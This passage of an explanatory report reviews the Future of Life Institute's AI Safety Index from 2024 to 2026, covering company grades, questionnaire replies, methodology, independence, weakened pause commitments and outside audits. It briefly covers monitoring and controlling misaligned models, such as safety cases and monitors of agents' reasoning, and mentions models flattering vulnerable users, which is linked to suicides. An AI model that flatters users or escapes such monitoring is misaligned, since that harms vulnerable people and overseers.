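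Another reviewer, David Krueger, called it "horrifying" that companies whose leaders think AI could end humanity have no strategy to prevent it. This was too strong if a research agenda like Anthropic's counts as a strategy, but no company had officially committed itself to a plan that explained how it would keep superintelligence under control. A company could publish such a plan, including what it would do if its research failed, without having solved alignment first. Krueger's criticism is harder for the companies to dismiss than Russell's because it doesn't depend on guarantees.

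FLI has since relaxed the wording of its scale. By July 2026, a company could earn a C with a basic strategy, general preparedness and a focus on research, even if it had few technical or measurable safeguards. An A still required quantitative safeguards but no longer required guarantees. Yet the highest grade was still a D+, as in 2024, so strict wording can't be the whole explanation for the low grades. The comparison is imperfect because the panel and the evidence had also changed. The new definition of a C arguably describes Anthropic and Google DeepMind quite well, so some reviewers may also have applied a stricter standard of their own.

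### Grades and strategies since 2024

In the July 2025 edition, no company scored above a D for existential safety planning. One reviewer told the Future of Life Institute that none had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan". The table shows the grades in the other editions.

| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | D- | D | D+ |
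| Google DeepMind | D | D | D |
| Meta | F | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

Existential safety is now more clearly the weakest area. Among the original six companies, its average letter grade rose only from 0.50 in 2024 to 0.60 in July 2026, while the average for safety frameworks rose from 0.45 to 1.73. FLI had softened the wording of both grading scales by then. Frameworks probably improved more because companies can improve them by writing a better document, whereas a credible plan for superintelligence also depends on unsolved research.

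Google DeepMind's safety team has published the fullest strategy since 2024, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The team considered AI at roughly the level of the top 1% of skilled adults. It divided the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrated on the first two. The Future of Life Institute summarised the strategy in the July 2026 edition of the index.

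The team proposed two defences against misalignment. Developers would train the model to behave well and secure the surrounding system in case the training fails. Before releasing a model, they would make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. They could argue that the model is incapable of causing severe harm, or that their controls would catch any attempt.

This is much closer to the systematic approach the team lacked in 2024, but Google DeepMind's grade did not change. FLI treated the paper as the safety team's research agenda and still found no explicit company strategy. The proposal also seems better suited to AI near human level than to superintelligence, because people will find it harder to catch misbehaviour by a system much more capable than they are.

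OpenAI improved the most, from a D- to a D+. It now uses a reasoning model to monitor its internal coding agents, including their written reasoning, and flag suspicious actions to the company. It has also committed $7.5 million to independent alignment research. Despite these practical measures, FLI found no explicit strategy at OpenAI either.

Anthropic's newer documents give more detail about its methods. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of having tools by 2027 that can reliably detect most problems in a model. Sam Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposed continuous testing and overlapping safeguards that could catch what others missed. But in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models. Whether it delays now depends partly on whether it has a significant lead over competitors,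 which gives it a weaker plan for its own pessimistic scenario.

The other companies have done less. Meta added loss of control to the risks in its safety framework, but it dropped its commitment to stop development at the highest risk level and now commits to continuing with safeguards. Z.ai told FLI that it had a strategy but had not made it public.

Some reviewers doubted that the leading companies were relying on the right methods. One objected to interpretability as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention", and because finding most problems still leaves some undetected. Detection can prevent harm if someone stops the model in time, so the objection is strongest when the alert comes after the model has acted. A reviewer also criticised reliance on alignment, arguing that some of the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, came from models that were too eager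 to please or obey. But flattering a vulnerable user could also count as a failure of alignment, since it doesn't serve that person's interests.

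## How did companies and critics respond, and have the grades changed since?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI did not respond to a request for comment from TIME, one of the first outlets to cover the index. TIME could not reach Zhipu AI, the sixth company graded. The best record of how the companies regarded the project is what they sent FLI before the grading.

### The companies' replies

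The Future of Life Institute printed the companies' replies to its questionnaire in an appendix. OpenAI declined to share information. Meta sent five documents, including its Llama 3 research paper and Mark Zuckerberg's essay on open source. Anthropic sent 14 links and suggested they would answer many of the questions. Google DeepMind sorted its links under the questionnaire's headings and added nine interviews with its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg.

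These documents explained the companies' policies but left many of FLI's questions unanswered, such as how much each company spent on hiring outsiders to try to break into its systems. Answering 78 questions takes time, and companies may have good reasons to keep such details from attackers, but they could have skipped the sensitive questions, as xAI and Zhipu AI did.

xAI's answers were short and unflattering. Besides replying "Not E's style" about internal review of model releases, it reported that it had no AI cybersecurity experts in February 2024 and did not enforce multifactor authentication on all its platforms. Zhipu AI wrote "Not convenient to disclose" eight times, including when FLI asked whether it checked models for catastrophic capabilities during training. Neither company answered the question about how high a probability of global catastrophe it would accept without pausing.

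### Does the index measure safety?

In the July 2025 edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it had difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing can look the same to a reviewer as one that doesn't test them. A low grade for secrecy is still justified, because people outside a company have no reason to count on precautions they can't see, but it doesn't show that the company's models are dangerous. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* noted that the July 2026 grades are averaged expert opinions, not the results of an audit.

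Under this method, a company with embarrassing practices might also score higher by staying quiet than by answering frankly. xAI's frank answers gave the reviewers evidence for its F in governance, whereas OpenAI's refusal to answer lowered its overall score by at most 0.17 points.

FLI also wrote in July 2025 that it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Zhipu AI's 2024 answers illustrate the problem. The company told FLI that it had 50 cybersecurity experts, but according to another of its answers, only one person in its information security centre monitored its networks, while nearly all the others controlled its models' output. Zhipu AI also reported that it watermarked everything its models produced, but FLI could not find this documented on the company's website. FLI did publish the answers in full, so readers can find such contradictions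 themselves.

Another problem is that one letter grade can cover very different things. In 2024, both carbon offsets and resistance to jailbreaks counted towards the grade for current harms, and readers can't tell how much weight either received. FLI had dropped carbon offsets by July 2025, which made the domain more coherent. A year later, it broadened the domain again by adding military work and companies' responses to past incidents.

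Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the rival scorecard AI Lab Watch, has similar doubts about its scores. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman described the site as mostly a collection of information but considered the scores much better than nothing. The same could be said of FLI's index, whose grading sheets are more informative than its letter grades.

### FLI's independence

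In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that its panel shares significant concerns about advanced AI. This was also true in 2024. When Tegmark invited the panel, Krueger was already working to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and Russell and Bengio were among the best-known scientists warning about it.

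These views probably influenced the grades for existential safety most. Leaving that domain out of the 2024 averages would not change the ranking. Anthropic would score 2.24 instead of 2.13 and still get a C. Only Zhipu AI and Meta would get higher grades, a D+ and a D-. The reviewers' concerns could have lowered grades in other domains too, but general pessimism would affect all the companies and so change their ranking less. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, who used a fixed points system a year earlier, also ranked Anthropic first and Meta last.

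The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since made the problem of independence worse. In December 2025 it added an indicator for whether a company had endorsed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a campaign FLI runs itself, so a company can now improve its grade by agreeing with FLI. According to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), its signatories want governments to prohibit superintelligence unless developers can control it and the public backs it. The indicator is only one of ten in its domain, so its effect is probably small.

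FLI also draws political conclusions from the results. Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that a lack of regulation was to blame for that December's low grades. He may be right, but grades based on what companies do can't show why they do it.

A different concern is that FLI's index might favor xAI because of FLI's ties to Elon Musk, the company's founder. Musk donated $10 million to FLI in 2015 for AI safety research and signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause. There is little sign that these ties helped xAI, which finished second from last in 2024. Its one good result, in transparency and communication, owed a lot to Musk's public views on AI risk and regulation. Reviewers who shared those views might have rewarded them even if he had never donated.

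### A safety engineer's response

John McDermid, who directs the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, was not surprised by the low grades. In the university's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024), he argued that the companies' frameworks relied on testing models after development instead of designing them to be safe. He had heard companies present these frameworks at a conference in Berkeley the month before.

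For general AI tools that people use online, McDermid said the only realistic approach for now is to test for broad harms and guard against them, which requires a better "science of evaluation". For AI that controls physical systems, McDermid recommended the layered protections that engineers already use in aviation, so that no single failure can kill anyone. For example, the British company SAIF Systems was developing drones controlled by language models, with separate, conventionally certifiable controls to keep them out of no-fly zones.

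This works well for the drone because simple software can check its position without understanding the model. No comparable check can determine whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a biological weapon. McDermid acknowledged that applying safety engineering to general-purpose models was still a research question. The response supports the panel's low opinion of the frameworks, but its remedy applies mainly to physical systems, which the index barely covers.

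### Grades in later editions

FLI has published three more editions. The table shows the overall grades of the original six companies, with their scores.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
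| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |

The average score of these six rose from 1.25 to 1.74 in the first year, then fell to 1.63. OpenAI gained the most over the whole period, while xAI and Z.ai ended lower than they began. Among the newcomers in July 2026, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek scored 0.87 and 0.47, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

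Some changes in letter grades mean very little. In the July 2026 edition, OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03, and the Future of Life Institute called the same result a C+ elsewhere in that edition.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is a risk. Benchmarks of a model's default behaviour may miss controls that users add later. But the reviewers also faulted Mistral for having no safety framework and for its leaders playing down the risks of advanced AI. Mistral could fix both problems without restricting access to its models.

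### Are the editions comparable?

FLI changed the companies, indicators and reviewers every time.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies graded | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies that answered the survey | xAI, Zhipu AI | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

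Changes to the survey are one reason to be careful when comparing grades from the first two editions. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute shortened the survey to 34 questions, focusing on whistleblowing, outside testing and companies' internal use of their models. It also made participation an indicator for the reviewers to weigh and no longer described an automatic deduction for not participating. That deduction had lowered Google DeepMind's 2024 score by either 0.05 or 0.17 points. The company gained only 0.21 points between the two editions, so much of its improvement might come from the change in method.

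Participation can still raise a grade, both directly and by giving reviewers more evidence. In a press release, the Future of Life Institute partly attributed OpenAI's rise past Google DeepMind in July 2025 to its sharing information for the index. Meta answered for the first time in July 2026 and moved up to fourth place. xAI failed to answer for the first time and dropped to seventh, but the reviewers also criticised it over reports that Grok had generated sexual images of minors.

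Tegmark told Axios that the growing participation "shows that they care". It shows that more companies think the index is worth responding to, but it is weaker evidence that they have changed how they develop AI.

FLI also moved indicators between domains. In July 2025 it counted lobbying under governance instead of transparency, but by December it had moved lobbying back to transparency. The governance grades of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all lobbied against safety rules, then rose, while those of Anthropic and xAI, which had been friendlier to regulation, fell. One would expect these changes from the move alone, although the companies' governance was changing too.

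The grades for current harms have a similar problem. OpenAI fell from a B to a C- between July and December 2025. Cumming attributed the general decline in this domain largely to incidents involving ChatGPT, which reviewers linked to psychosis and suicide. But FLI had also dropped two tests of resistance to attack from the evidence and added benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

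The graders changed as well. Only Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell served on all four panels. Bengio left after the first edition because he lacked time. In July 2025 FLI took its safety framework grades from SaferAI. In July 2026 it used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but its own panel set those grades.

The Chinese companies' scores suggest that the context given to reviewers can matter. In July 2025 FLI conceded that its method was "rather Western-centric", because it rewarded companies for regulating themselves, while Chinese companies already had to follow binding rules. For the December edition it gave the panel an explanation of Chinese regulation, and Yi Zeng, an AI professor in Beijing, joined as a reviewer. Z.ai's score rose from 0.62 to 1.12 and DeepSeek's from 0.37 to 1.02. Both scores fell in July 2026, although Zeng was still on the panel and FLI still provided the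 explanation, so these changes can't fully explain the scores.

Comparing grades within an edition is therefore safer than comparing them between editions. The gap between the top three companies and the others is probably the most reliable trend, because it has persisted through every change of method since July 2025.

### Weaker commitments to pause

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic had made pausing depend partly on its rivals, and OpenAI had revised its framework to let it adjust its requirements if a competitor was less careful. Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier framework, and the reviewers judged that Meta had backslid too.

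There is a reasonable argument for making a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. If a careful company stops while a reckless one continues, the pause may only give the reckless company the lead. But when every company sets such conditions, one company's lapse can excuse all the others. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", presumably because competitors had more to learn from Anthropic than from any other company.

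Russell went further in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, saying that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates the content of the frameworks. They allow such a release under certain conditions, which is worrying, but they don't show that companies plan one.

These retreats did not necessarily lower a company's grade. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B- in the same edition that criticised it for weakening its promise to stop. The reviewers valued the detail of its new framework, including its risk thresholds and provisions for outside review.

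Several companies have become more willing to discuss a collective pause. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to FLI, all three would pause only if competitors in several countries stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. None had committed to pausing first or defined what would trigger a pause.

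### Outside checks

The 2024 panel wanted third parties to check each company's risk assessments and compliance with its own safety framework. Maharaj told TIME that good intentions can easily mislead you "if nobody's holding you accountable".

Progress was slow, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had paid some of their outside testers, which could make them less willing to criticise the companies. OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had been using its model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. Testing that late can still protect the public, but it can't prevent harm from earlier use inside the company.

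Anthropic's written framework came closest to what the panel wanted. It provided for third parties to check whether the company followed its own procedures, and for outside reviews of its risk reports. But the Future of Life Institute quoted a criticism that Anthropic's risk assessment had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

Other companies had promised less. FLI advised Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to create a way to audit its safety framework, while xAI's framework named no audit or oversight body. FLI's reviewers can't do these audits themselves, because they rely mainly on what companies publish or choose to tell them.

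Companies now face some outside pressure from state laws. For the July 2026 edition, FLI showed the panel relevant provisions of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which were in force or due to take effect. It offered them as background, not as a grading standard.
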